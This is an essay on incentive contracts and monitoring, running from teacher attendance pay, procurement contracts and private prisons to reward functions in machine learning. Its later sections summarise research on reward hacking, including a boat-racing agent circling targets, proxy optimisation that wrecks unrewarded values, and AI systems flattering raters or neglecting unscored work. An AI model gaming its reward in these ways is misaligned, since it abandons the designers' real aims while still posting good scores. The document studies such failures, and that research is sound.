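*Optimal Incentive Contract with Costly and Flexible Monitoring* (Li and Yang, 2016) models a principal who sorts everything she could learn about the agent into a few grades. More detailed grades cost more to record and process. For an agent who either works hard or doesn't, the best system gives the same grade to performances that are about equally strong evidence of slacking. Li and Yang think this explains why employers turn reports from supervisors, colleagues and customers into a single rating such as "satisfactory". When the agent has several tasks, the principal should monitor most closely where he is most tempted to slack. Cheaper monitoring should also lead to more pay for individual performance and less for group performance.

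### How paying for conduct goes wrong

In the earlier example of an owner who visits the field, her measure of effort was inexact, but the grower couldn't influence the error. Real workers can influence it by looking busy when the owner arrives or staying late without doing much.

Baker's geometry of distorted measures can be used to calculate how much surplus is lost when monitoring picks up the wrong kind of effort. Suppose the grower can spend effort on the crop or on looking busy, the two are equally tiring, and the owner's visits pick up both equally, but only work on the crop has value. Even if the visits involve no random error, the best linear contract gets 50% of the first-best surplus. If looking busy impresses her twice as much as real work does, the share falls to 20%. Visiting more often doesn't help unless she also gets better at telling the two apart.

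Rules also cause trouble when they don't fit the situation, as with the grower told to spray every Tuesday. Ouchi says that no organization can write rules for everything, but that a fairly small set can cover perhaps 90% of events and a supervisor can handle the rest. Input-based pay then needs someone with the authority to suspend the rules, as well as someone to check that workers follow them.

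Close monitoring may also discourage initiative. Ouchi argues that it offends people's sense of autonomy, so they do only what the rules require and then need even closer supervision. He cites sociologists and psychologists for this but doesn't test it himself. He also warns that when nobody understands how conduct leads to results, precise measurement tends to reward a narrow range of bad habits, whereas judging people by their aims lets them experiment.

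### Paying teachers to turn up

Input-based pay should do best when the input is easy to verify, hard to fake and clearly needed. Teacher attendance in rural India came close to meeting these conditions. In *Incentives Work* (2012), Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan report a randomized experiment in small village schools that a nonprofit ran in Rajasthan. The schools usually had one teacher each, so a school closed when its teacher was absent.

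Teachers in the treatment schools got a camera with a tamper-proof date and time stamp, and a pupil photographed the teacher and class at the start and end of each day. These teachers earned 500 rupees a month for up to 10 days of attendance and 50 rupees for each day beyond that. Teachers in the comparison schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month, which a treatment teacher could match by attending for 20 days.

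Teacher absence was about 42% in the comparison schools and 21% in the treatment schools. Pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations, a modest gain from a program that did not pay teachers for learning. When present, teachers in the treatment schools were as likely to be teaching as those in the comparison schools, so the multitask problem did not appear.

The pay seems to have mattered more than the cameras. A teacher who had missed most of a month could no longer earn a bonus by turning up, although the camera still recorded him. Such teachers became more likely to attend when a new month began and they could earn a bonus again.

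A similar scheme for government nurses in the same state failed, as Abhijit Banerjee, Duflo and Rachel Glennerster describe in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (2008). A nonprofit recorded the nurses' attendance, and the government agreed to penalize the worst absentees. Attendance improved sharply at first. The local health administration then let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", when they didn't have to be at the clinic, and within a year and a half the scheme had no effect.

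## Fixed-price and cost-plus contracts, and quality that cannot be specified

An employer can pay for conduct by paying for hours or attendance, and a buyer can do something similar by paying a firm's bills. In a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses what the supplier spends on the job and adds a fee. In a fixed-price contract, the two sides agree on the payment in advance and the supplier bears whatever the job costs. These appear to be the two most common contracts in private building work, according to *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2003).

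A fixed-price contract is output-based, because the builder earns the same for a finished house however much work it took. A cost-plus contract is input-based, but unlike the forcing contract on the tomato farm, it pays for hours and materials whether or not the builder used them well.

### How much of the cost the supplier bears

One formula covers both contracts and everything in between:

payment = F + (1 − β)C

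Here C is what the job costs the supplier, F is a fixed sum, and β is the share of the cost that the supplier bears. The contract is fixed-price if β is 1, and cost-plus with a fee of F if β is 0. The supplier keeps F − βC, so β acts as a piece rate on savings, with each dollar saved raising the supplier's profit by β dollars.

Suppose a job costs $90,000 if the contractor makes no special effort to economize. Saving e thousand dollars takes planning and haggling worth e²/20 thousand dollars, which the contractor can't bill for. If the contractor keeps β of each dollar saved, it economizes until saving one more dollar would take β dollars' worth of effort, which gives e = 10β.

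| Share of cost the contractor bears, β | Saving | Cost of the effort | Net gain | Contractor's share of a $10,000 overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cost-plus) | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $5,000 | $1,250 | $3,750 | $5,000 |
| 1 (fixed price) | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |

The last column shows the familiar trade-off between incentives and risk. But a large firm with many contracts can usually absorb a loss on one of them, so the main theories of procurement give other reasons why buyers don't always insist on a fixed price.

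### Letting the supplier choose the contract

A supplier usually knows more about its costs than the buyer does. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, whose 1993 book *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* is the standard treatment of the problem, proposed that the buyer offer a menu of contracts with different values of β and let the supplier pick.

Suppose that half of all contractors are efficient and could do the job for $84,000 without special effort, while the rest would need $90,000. The buyer can't tell which kind she is dealing with, and she needs the job done either way. Saving money takes both kinds the same effort as before. If she knew their costs, she could pay the efficient contractor $79,000 and the other $85,000, which would just cover their costs and effort. The table shows her options when she doesn't know their costs.

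| What the buyer offers | Payment to efficient contractor | Payment to other contractor | Average payment | Efficient contractor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus, no fee | $84,000 | $90,000 | $87,000 | $0 |
| One fixed price | $85,000 | $85,000 | $85,000 | $6,000 |
| A menu of two contracts | $81,400 | $86,800 | $84,100 | $2,400 |

The menu is a fixed price of $81,400 or a payment of $35,200 plus 60% of the cost. The less efficient contractor would lose money at the fixed price, so it takes the second contract, under which it bears 40% of the cost and cuts that cost by only $4,000. The efficient contractor would make $2,400 from either contract, so the buyer needs to add only a token amount to the fixed price to ensure that the contractor chooses it. The contractor then cuts the cost by the full $10,000.

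The efficient contractor's $2,400 is an agency rent, like the able tomato grower's. If it took the less efficient contractor's contract, it would finish the job for $6,000 less and keep 40% of the difference. Raising the less efficient contractor's share of the cost would make that contractor save more, but it would also raise the rent she pays the efficient one.

To write such a menu, the buyer needs a good idea of how costs vary among suppliers and must audit the costs of any supplier that takes the sharing contract. Evans (2010) writes that procurement contracts usually link payment to observed cost by a sophisticated rule. Building contracts seem to be simpler, which suggests that something other than hidden costs determines the choice of contract there.

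### When the plans change

Buildings rarely go up exactly as drawn. The architect may have made a mistake, the soil may differ from the survey, or the owner may want something else. Under a fixed-price contract, the builder doesn't have to do work beyond the original plans without more pay, so the two sides negotiate a change order, a written amendment that sets out the extra work and pay. By then the owner can't easily switch to another builder, and only the builder knows what the change will cost. Each side may also blame the other for the problem. Under a cost-plus contract, the builder makes the change and bills for it.

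Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, built a model of procurement around this difference and concluded that cost-plus is better for more complex projects. Bajari and colleagues give a simplified version. The buyer first decides how thoroughly to plan the project. Let τ be the chance that the plans cover everything that comes up, and let T be the complexity of the project. Planning costs d(τ, T), and more complex projects cost more to plan to the same standard. The buyer's gain is

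τv + (1 − τ)v′ − c − d(τ, T)

where v is the value of the project if the plans work, v′ is its value if they have to change, and c is the cost of building it. A fixed price lowers c, because the builder economizes. It also lowers v′, because the two sides waste time and goodwill on renegotiation.

For example, suppose the project is worth 100 if the plans work. If they don't, it is worth 90 under cost-plus and 60 under a fixed price. Building costs 60 under cost-plus and 50 under a fixed price, and planning costs Tτ²/2. The table shows the buyer's best choice of τ and her gain.

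| Complexity, T | Fixed price: chance plans work | Fixed price: gain | Cost-plus: chance plans work | Cost-plus: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 45 | 100% | 35 |
| 20 | 100% | 40 | 50% | 32.5 |
| 40 | 100% | 30 | 25% | 31.3 |
| 80 | 50% | 20 | 13% | 30.6 |

The fixed price is better until T reaches about 37. Under a fixed price, changes are expensive, so the buyer has to plan carefully, and careful planning costs more as the project becomes more complex. Under cost-plus, she can start with rough plans and work out the details along the way.

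This seems to contradict Prendergast, who argued that uncertainty favors output pay, but the contracts count different things as output. The manager in Armenia earned a share of profit, which is still worth having when circumstances change. A builder on a fixed price has to deliver a particular building, which the owner may no longer want if circumstances change. Output pay works well when it is uncertain how to reach a goal, but badly when the goal itself is uncertain and the contract spells it out in detail.

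### Evidence from buildings and roads

Bajari and colleagues tested the complexity prediction on about 4,100 private, non-residential building projects in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. Their data showed how each owner chose the builder, but not which type of contract they used. Industry sources told them that practically all competitively bid contracts were fixed-price and that most negotiated ones were cost-plus, so they treated negotiation as a sign of cost-plus.

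Owners negotiated with a builder of their choice on 43% of the projects, invited selected firms to bid on 37%, and held open competitions on 18%. They were more likely to negotiate on more complex projects, as judged by estimated value, floor area and the number of trades involved. The effect was clear but not large. In the largest sample, of 3,030 projects, doubling both value and floor area raised the odds of negotiation by about 25%, which would take a 43% chance of negotiation to about 49%.

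Size is only a rough measure of complexity. Larger projects in the data received more bids, which counts against the possibility that very large projects attract too few bidders for a competition. A harder objection is that owners may negotiate to get a builder's advice before the plans are final. Competitive bidding discourages builders from giving that advice, because a bidder who spots a flaw that will lead to a profitable change order has an incentive to say nothing, bid low and collect later. Bajari and colleagues think complexity and the need for early advice both matter, but acknowledge that their data can't separate the two.

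In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, a study of highway paving, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) estimated that the costs of adapting contracts after signing account for 7.5 to 14% of the winning bid. The estimates come from a model of how firms bid, since nobody records these costs directly. An earlier version of the study put the average at about 10% and found much smaller distortions from bidders' private information and local market power. If that holds more widely, hidden costs of the kind Laffont and Tirole studied matter less than changes to the plans, at least where several firms compete for the work.

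### Savings that lower quality

A supplier on a fixed price gains from every saving, including those that make the result worse. If the contract can specify quality and a court can check it, the buyer can rule out harmful savings. Laffont and Tirole showed that when quality can't be specified or checked, strong incentives to cut costs lower both cost and quality. A cost-plus contract is then more attractive because the buyer pays for good materials and extra care, so the supplier has no reason to skimp on them. Cost-plus doesn't reward quality either, so it works best with a supplier that takes some pride in the job or wants to be hired again.

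Suppose a firm runs a prison and finds two ways of saving $10,000 a year. It could hire untrained guards, which would do $25,000 worth of harm to safety. Or it could buy food in bulk, which would make the meals slightly duller, a loss worth $2,000. The contract doesn't cover either.

| Contract | Untrained guards? | Bulk food? | Savings minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | Yes | Yes | −$7,000 |
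| Cost-plus | No | No | $0 |
| Complete contract that covers both | No | Yes | +$8,000 |

Under cost-plus, the firm makes neither saving because the government would get all the money. Which contract is better depends on how much harm untrained guards do. If they did only $15,000 of harm, the fixed-price contract would be $3,000 better than cost-plus.

The example assumes that the government doesn't find out in time. If it did, it would pay the firm to keep its trained guards. Suppose the two sides split the $15,000 net gain from that deal evenly. The firm would get the $10,000 it was about to save plus $7,500, so it would have good reason to think up harmful savings in order to be paid not to make them.

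### A contractor or a public employee

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, compared a private contractor with a public employee rather than comparing two payment formulas. They assumed that neither costs nor quality can be proved in court, which rules out cost sharing. The outcome depends on who owns the facility, such as a prison, because the owner decides anything the contract leaves out.

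The manager of the prison can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. Cutting costs saves c(e) but does harm b(e), and improving quality adds q(i). The best levels of effort maximize

c(e) − b(e) + q(i) − e − i

A private contractor can cut costs without the government's approval, so he keeps the whole saving and ignores the harm to quality. To be paid for improving quality, he has to renegotiate with the government, and he gets half the gain. A public employee needs approval for either kind of change, so he has to bargain over cost cuts too, where the gain is the saving minus the harm. His bargaining position is also weaker, because the government could replace him and still use part of his idea. If λ is the fraction of the gain that the government would lose without him, he gets λ/2 of the gain.

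| | Weight on savings | Weight on harm | Weight on better quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Private contractor | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Public employee | λ/2 | λ/2 | λ/2 |

The contractor therefore cuts costs too much and improves quality too little, while the employee does too little of both. Costs are always lower with the contractor, but quality may be higher or lower, because he also has at least as much reason as the employee to improve it. Hart and colleagues note that in Laffont and Tirole's theory, by contrast, stronger incentives only lower quality.

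A numerical example shows when each arrangement is better. Suppose λ is ½, effort e saves 2√(200e), and each dollar saved lowers quality by a fixed fraction of a dollar. Effort i adds 2√(200i) to quality if there is much room for improvement and 2√(20i) if there is little. The table gives the total gain.

| Harm per $1 saved | Much room to improve: contractor | Much room to improve: employee | Little room to improve: contractor | Little room to improve: employee |
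|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 270 | 144 | 135 | 65 |
| $0.50 | 150 | 109 | 15 | 31 |
| $0.80 | 30 | 91 | −105 | 12 |

The contractor is better when savings do little harm, and can be better even when they do moderate harm if there are many improvements to be made. Hart and colleagues put garbage collection in the first group, since a badly maintained truck does little damage to the service. They also favor private weapons makers, because the government can write performance requirements for a weapon and needs new designs. (Their model assumes that a saving never does more harm than it is worth, so it leaves out cases as bad as the untrained guards, where the argument for a public employee would be stronger still.)

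Competition can remove the contractor's incentive to cut quality if customers can judge quality and go elsewhere, because he then loses money when he does harm. This might work for schools. It wouldn't work for prisons if inmates chose the prison, since contractors could attract them with gangs, drugs and easy escapes.

### Private prisons

Hart and colleagues think prisons are close to the case where the public employee is better. They estimate that private prisons cost perhaps 10% less per prisoner, mainly because they pay guards less. Part of this saving comes from avoiding the premium that unions win for public guards, which doesn't reduce quality. Another part comes from hiring less qualified people.

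Contracts can cover a good deal of prison life. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, 38 of them mandatory, on matters such as the number of meals and the hours between them. Most concern procedures, such as having a written policy, rather than results. They are vague about the use of force and barely cover the quality of guards. A contract in Nashville, Tennessee, required only a quarter of the security staff to have a year's experience when the prison opened.

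The evidence on quality was thin. Tennessee compared one private prison with two public ones over 15 months and rated all three highly. The private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 at the public prisons, and 30 uses of force, compared with 4 and 6. State officials played down these differences because the prisons may have reported incidents differently. In a survey of three women's prisons in New Mexico, the private one did better.

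The other case was a detention center in Elizabeth, New Jersey, that the company ESMOR ran for the federal immigration service. ESMOR won the contract with a much lower bid, partly by assuming lower wages. The contract specified what kind of guards to hire, but ESMOR found it could hire people who had guarded goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. But ESMOR also broke the contract's training requirements, and the immigration service did little about it, so not all of this was a problem of noncontractible quality.

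### Fixed prices as federal policy

The United States government moved further toward fixed prices when Executive Order 14402, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), made them the default for federal purchasing from April 30, 2026. Officials must justify any other kind of contract in writing, and the head of the agency must approve it if its value exceeds $100 million at the Department of War, $35 million at NASA, $25 million at the Department of Homeland Security or $10 million elsewhere. Agencies also had 90 days to review their 10 largest contracts that were not fixed-price and try to renegotiate them.

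The order exempts research, early development of major systems, and emergencies from both the approval rule and the review. In these cases the buyer is least able to say in advance what she wants, so the exemptions fit Bajari and Tadelis's theory. The order also cites about $120 billion committed to cost-reimbursement consulting contracts in fiscal year 2024. Its claim that such contracts lead to poorly defined deliverables fits the theory less well. In the theory, buyers choose cost-plus when they can't define the deliverable, so the poor definition can be the reason for the contract type. Requiring a fixed price would then lead to more planning, more change orders or a worse result. It would save money only on contracts where officials could have written a clear specification and didn't.

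The new purchasing rules of July 1 tell agencies to consider fixed prices for parts of a job when they can't set one for the whole, according to the National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026). The rules also require special approval for large contracts that pay a fixed sum for a set amount of effort, under which the government is still buying hours.

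In autumn 2026 the Department of War added that contractors may keep what they save under a fixed price, as ExecutiveGov reported in *DOW Backs Contractor Efficiency Gains on Fixed-Price Awards*. The department also said it would consider past savings when setting prices for later production runs, which weakens the incentive to cut costs. Suppose a contractor saves $1 on each unit, and the department responds by cutting the price of the next, equally large run by 50 cents a unit. The contractor keeps 75% of the saving over the two runs, so its β is 0.75 even though both contracts have a fixed price.

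## What in a contract corresponds to what in a reward function

Reward functions have gaps, as prison contracts do, and most of the economists' terms have some counterpart in machine learning.

| In a contract | In a reward function | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Return, the sum of the rewards in an attempt | Close, though a learning system can't spend it |
| Performance measure | The record that the reward depends on, such as a match with the answer key | Nearly exact |
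| Unmeasured task | A feature that the reward leaves out | Nearly exact |
| Output-based pay | Outcome reward | Close |
| Input-based pay | A lasting reward for steps, length or format | Close |
| Advance on final pay | Potential-based shaping, explained below | Exact arithmetic |
| Cost of effort | A limit on computing, or a penalty for changing the model | Loose |
| Piece rate | Size of the reward relative to that penalty | Loose |
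| Renegotiation | The designer rewrites the reward | Loose, since the system doesn't have to agree |
| Terms implied by law and custom | Nothing, unless the designer supplies it | No counterpart |
| Fixed wage and participation constraint | Nothing | No counterpart |
| Risk premium | Nothing | No counterpart |

A fixed wage persuades the tomato grower to sign the contract. A learning system can't turn down its task, so a fixed reward has no such role, and adding 10 points to every attempt does not change the ranking of policies. Adding a point for every step can change the ranking, because the system can then score more by making the attempt last longer, much as a worker on hourly pay can earn more by taking longer.

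The piece rate is harder to translate. If the owner doubles it, the grower works harder, because he weighs the money against the effort. If a designer doubles every reward, the best policy stays the same, because a plain reward function includes nothing to weigh the reward against. Language-model training often does include a penalty to weigh against the reward, for moving too far from the base model (the model before this stage of training).

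Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) study that case in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. Suppose the base model answers a political question with a slanted reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted reply at 1 and the neutral one at 2. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each reply's old probability by exp(reward/penalty weight) and rescales. With a penalty weight of 1 and the user's true values as rewards, the neutral reply's probability rises only to 23%. With rewards of 0 for the slanted reply and 3 for the neutral one, it rises to 69%, and the user's average value rises from 1.23 to 1.69.

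So the designer should exaggerate the reward, whereas in the linear model the owner should set a piece rate below the full value of output. The owner has to compensate the grower for effort and risk. The penalty in training only serves to keep the model fluent, so the user loses nothing directly when the reward outweighs it.

Too much exaggeration also causes problems. In experiments on methods that steer a trained model as it generates text, Wang and colleagues found reward hacking, which can make the text incoherent. Capping the reward reduced the problem. This is a recent example of gaming an outcome score, since the reward model grades the whole reply. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof by Khalaf and colleagues that in this setting true performance first rises and then falls as the method pushes the score higher.

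### A reward function as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that designers should expect gaps in a reward function for the same reasons that lawyers expect gaps in a contract. A complete contract would perfectly align the agent's interests with the principal's by setting the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Even simple contracts are incomplete. An order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

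Contracts have gaps because people can't foresee everything, because drafting and enforcement cost money, and because some things are impossible to describe or verify. Reward designers also overlook circumstances and run out of time, and they want some things that no known technique can reward. In both fields, people sometimes leave a gap on purpose and plan to fill it when they know more. A party to a contract may also keep quiet about a missing clause to protect private information, but this reason carries over poorly because designers don't bargain with a machine over its reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

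OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score highly by circling a group of targets, and it never finished the race. Points were a reasonable measure of how well human players raced, but the designers hadn't considered a player who would ignore the race.

They also apply the multitask model to a self-driving car. A designer can easily reward a fast trip but not courtesy to other drivers, so she may do better to reward speed less than she could. Sometimes she should leave a good measure out of the reward altogether, for the same reason that a school might pay teachers a fixed wage.

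Another option is like renting the grower the field. A system that tags photos for a social network could get a reward based on the network's size, its advertising revenue and its bad publicity, as well as on the tags. When Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas, it probably made all three worse. But thousands of other things affect a company's revenue, so the effect of a single tag would be very hard to detect.

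Contracts and reward functions differ most in situations they don't mention. Suppose a mover earns a fee for each box she carries across a room, and there is a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because if she broke it, she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Lawyers would say that her contract has implied terms, which courts and customs supply. A robot's reward for each box comes with no such terms, so training gives the robot no reason to avoid the vase.

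Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't think designers can fill the gaps in a reward function by listing the norms, because the right action depends on the setting. A robot rewarded for moving boxes might be right to knock over a vase in its path if the boxes hold urgent medical supplies and nobody cares about the vase, but not if the vase is sacred. They conjecture that a robust solution needs systems that can consult outside norms the way people do. Language models trained on human writing have presumably absorbed many norms about vases, but this helps only if the reward doesn't train them out of following those norms.

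### When an incomplete reward does unlimited harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how bad the gap between a reward and what people value can get. In its model, people want more of each of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited. The reward is only a proxy for what people value because it leaves out some of these attributes. The system keeps changing the world until it can't raise the proxy any further.

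The first theorem in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) is that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute the reward leaves out will be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the system could still increase the reward by taking resources from it. In the paper's example of a recommendation feed, people care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but the reward covers only the first two. Total value rises at first and then falls, and the same happens whichever two attributes the reward covers.

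Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a simpler example. People care equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and any combination with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 is possible. The best choice is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If the reward counts only happiness, the system's outcome depends on how low beauty can go, as the table shows.

| Lowest possible beauty | Happiness | Total value |
|---|---|---|
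| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −2 | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Happiness barely rises after the first row, but the system accepts each trade because the reward gives beauty no weight.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that trade-offs must eventually become unfavorable. Formally, for any level of value, the feasible states that reach that level must form a compact set, so moving in one direction forever would eventually exhaust the resources or reduce value below that level. The second is that some attribute outside the reward can fall far enough.

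For any level of value, however low, one of the feasible states that reach it has the highest proxy score. From that state, the system can still raise the score by taking a little more from an attribute the reward ignores. The highest scores therefore occur in states whose value is below that level. Because this holds for every level, value can fall without limit if the attributes can.

The first condition matters because neglect can be harmless. Suppose any combination with x + y ≤ 5 is feasible, each unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x, and the reward counts only y. The system can lower x indefinitely to raise y, and total value keeps rising.

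Neth has two objections. First, under the theorem, the proxy would do great harm if attributes could fall far enough, but they may not be able to. In the table's first row, a world that started with 2 of each attribute, for a total of 4, ends up slightly better off. Second, the compactness condition rules out any scale of value with a worst possible outcome, and a proxy can do harm on such a scale.

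He proposes another condition, that some attribute outside the reward is above its minimum today and every feasible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. A world that starts with 3 of each attribute meets this condition, and its value falls from 6 to 4.25. The condition supports a more modest claim, and it comes close to assuming the answer, because once the first theorem puts the attribute at its minimum, the result is worse by assumption.

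The multitask model gives less extreme results because the teacher has a cost of effort and the school can lower the bonus. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's system has no cost of effort, so it goes to the same extreme whether the reward is large or small.

They offer two remedies. The system could leave the attributes outside the reward unchanged, or people could keep rewriting the reward to cover whatever currently adds the most value for the resources it uses. The second works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up and doesn't waste resources. The designer can change the reward without negotiating, whereas a homeowner has to negotiate a change order with her builder. Neth points out that the designer would need to measure every attribute to know which ones to reward, and designers use proxies because they can't measure them all. He suggests the cruder rule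 of stopping when things seem to be getting worse.

### The multitask model as a theory of reward hacking

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, put a limit on effort back in. An AI system has a fixed budget to divide among several qualities of its work, and the evaluation scores only some of them. Let w be what a quality is really worth to the designer and r the weight the score gives it. The system acts as if each quality had these weights:

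- λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation scores it
- (1 − λ)w if it doesn't

Here λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the score, rather than the designer's real aims, guides the system's behavior. Wang and Huang suggest estimating it by comparing how the system behaves with and without evaluation. They prove that the system always puts too little effort into the unscored qualities.

Suppose there are two qualities, each worth 1, and the evaluation scores only the first, with r = 1 and λ = 0.5. The weights are then 1 and 0.5. Effort e produces √e of either quality, and the budget is 1. The system does best when another bit of effort adds the same weighted amount to each:

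1/(2√e₁) = 0.5/(2√e₂)

This makes e₁ four times e₂, so effort splits 0.8 to 0.2. The designer gets √0.8 + √0.2, or about 1.342. An even split would give her 1.414, so she loses about 5%. The table shows the results for other values of λ.

| Weight on the score, λ | Effort on scored quality | Effort on unscored quality | Value to designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.414 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.400 |
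| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.342 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1.213 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.000 |

Wang and Huang propose a distortion index, which divides the weight the system gives a quality by that quality's true worth. In the example, the index is 1 for the scored quality and 0.5 for the other. An employer can rarely look inside a performance measure, but a designer can often calculate how a reward model responds to each quality, so she could work out the index before releasing the system. For instance, if human raters tend to prefer pleasing answers to correct ones, the index would predict flattery.

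Whether a scored quality gets too much effort depends on how its weight compares with the others, not on its own index. Wang and Huang claim instead that a scored quality gets too little effort whenever its weight in the score is below its true worth. But if r is 0.8 in the example, the weights are 0.9 and 0.5, and the scored quality still gets 76% of the effort instead of half.

Much of the main result also follows from the assumed weights. An unscored quality gets a fraction 1 − λ of its true weight and every scored quality gets a larger fraction, so a system with a fixed budget has to shift effort toward the scored ones. Wang and Huang say the result follows from a few axioms that no alignment researcher should deny, one of which is that an evaluation records less than the full quality of the work. But a single grade that counted both qualities equally would satisfy that axiom and lead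 to an even split of effort. They answer a similar objection by saying that a single score can cover only one dimension of quality, but the designer's goal in their own model is also a single number. Effort is distorted when the score adds up the qualities in the wrong proportions, which is the point of Baker's two arrows.

In this model, the designer would also do best to score nothing, because the system spends its whole budget regardless and would divide it correctly without a score. The model therefore leaves out the reason for training on a score, which is to get better work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula balances the extra work a bonus produces against the work it displaces, and this model includes only the displaced work.

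Wang and Huang also argue that hacking gets worse without limit as a system gains tools. Each pair of tools can interact, so the number of qualities to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, while evaluation budgets grow more slowly. Suppose each tool adds one quality, one pair in five adds another, and evaluators score one quality per tool. With 10 tools, they score 10 of 19 qualities, or 53%. With 100 tools, they score 100 of 1,090, or 9%.

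Adding tools plausibly reduces the score's coverage, but it doesn't necessarily increase the harm. If all the qualities are worth the same and the other numbers stay as in the example, the designer loses 5.0% of the best possible value with 10 tools and 3.3% with 100. The loss falls because the system relies almost entirely on its understanding of the designer's aims when the score covers very little. If λ is 0.9, the loss rises from 21% to 43%, although it would shrink again with enough tools. The effect of adding tools therefore depends heavily on λ, which the model takes as given.

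### Step rewards that cancel out

According to Yang and colleagues, every step in most language model training earns zero until the final reward arrives. To help the system learn faster, a designer can reward progress along the way, but the boat race shows the danger of rewarding anything a system can collect repeatedly. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the same problem in the 1990s when they trained a system to ride a bicycle to a goal. Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the system earned a bonus for progress and learned to ride in circles.

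Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of step reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says how promising she thinks it is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which each later step's reward shrinks. Over an attempt of T steps, the extra rewards add up to

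[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every attempt, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends on where the attempt started and not on anything the system did. Every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of step reward will change the best policy in some environment.

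The robot arm from the first section shows the difference. Suppose it starts 30 centimeters from the cube, moves one centimeter per step and has 400 steps. Lifting the cube earns 100 points and ends the attempt, and γ is 1. One designer gives a point for every centimeter the arm moves closer and subtracts nothing when it moves away. Another uses a potential equal to the arm's progress so far, in centimeters.

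| What the arm does | No step reward | Repeatable bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches and lifts the cube | 100 | 130 | 100 |
| Approaches and hovers | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Approaches, then rocks back and forth | 0 | 215 | 0 |

With the repeatable bonus, the best policy is to rock back and forth until time runs out. The potential-based reward instead takes away a point for each centimeter the arm backs away, and the arm loses any points it has left when the attempt ends.

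Potential-based shaping works like an advance on a salesperson's commission, which the employer pays during the month and deducts at the end. If γ is below 1, the advance carries interest, so an arm that hovers at a potential of 30 with γ at 0.99 loses 0.3 points a step. The final settlement matters because a salesperson who quits before the end of the month may keep the advance, and an arm whose attempt ends without a settlement similarly keeps 30 points for hovering.

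A fully repaid advance gives a salesperson no extra reason to sell, though it may help her pay the rent. The corresponding step rewards are useful to a learning system as a hint from its designer. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no step rewards but starts with the potential built into its estimates of how good each state is. A bad hint can waste a lot of training (Brown University lecture slides, 2024), but it doesn't change which policy is best.

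For the same reason, potential-based shaping can't replace input-based pay. It can't correct a faulty final reward or make the arm handle the cube gently. A designer who cares about conduct needs rewards that the system keeps. Yang and colleagues list many such rewards for language models, covering length, format, style and grammar, and warn that each one gives the system something else to exploit. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each word loses 0.002. Solving a problem that takes 600 words then scores −0.2, so the best policy is to leave the answer blank, which scores 0.

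## Noise without risk aversion: what a noisy outcome costs a learning system

The risk premium has no counterpart in training because a standard learning system maximizes its expected return, regardless of how widely returns vary. Suppose one policy earns 1 point on every attempt, and another earns 2 points half the time and nothing the rest. Both have an expected return of 1, so training doesn't favor the steady one. In the linear model, the learning system corresponds to a risk-neutral agent (r = 0), who doesn't need the insurance that input-based pay provides.

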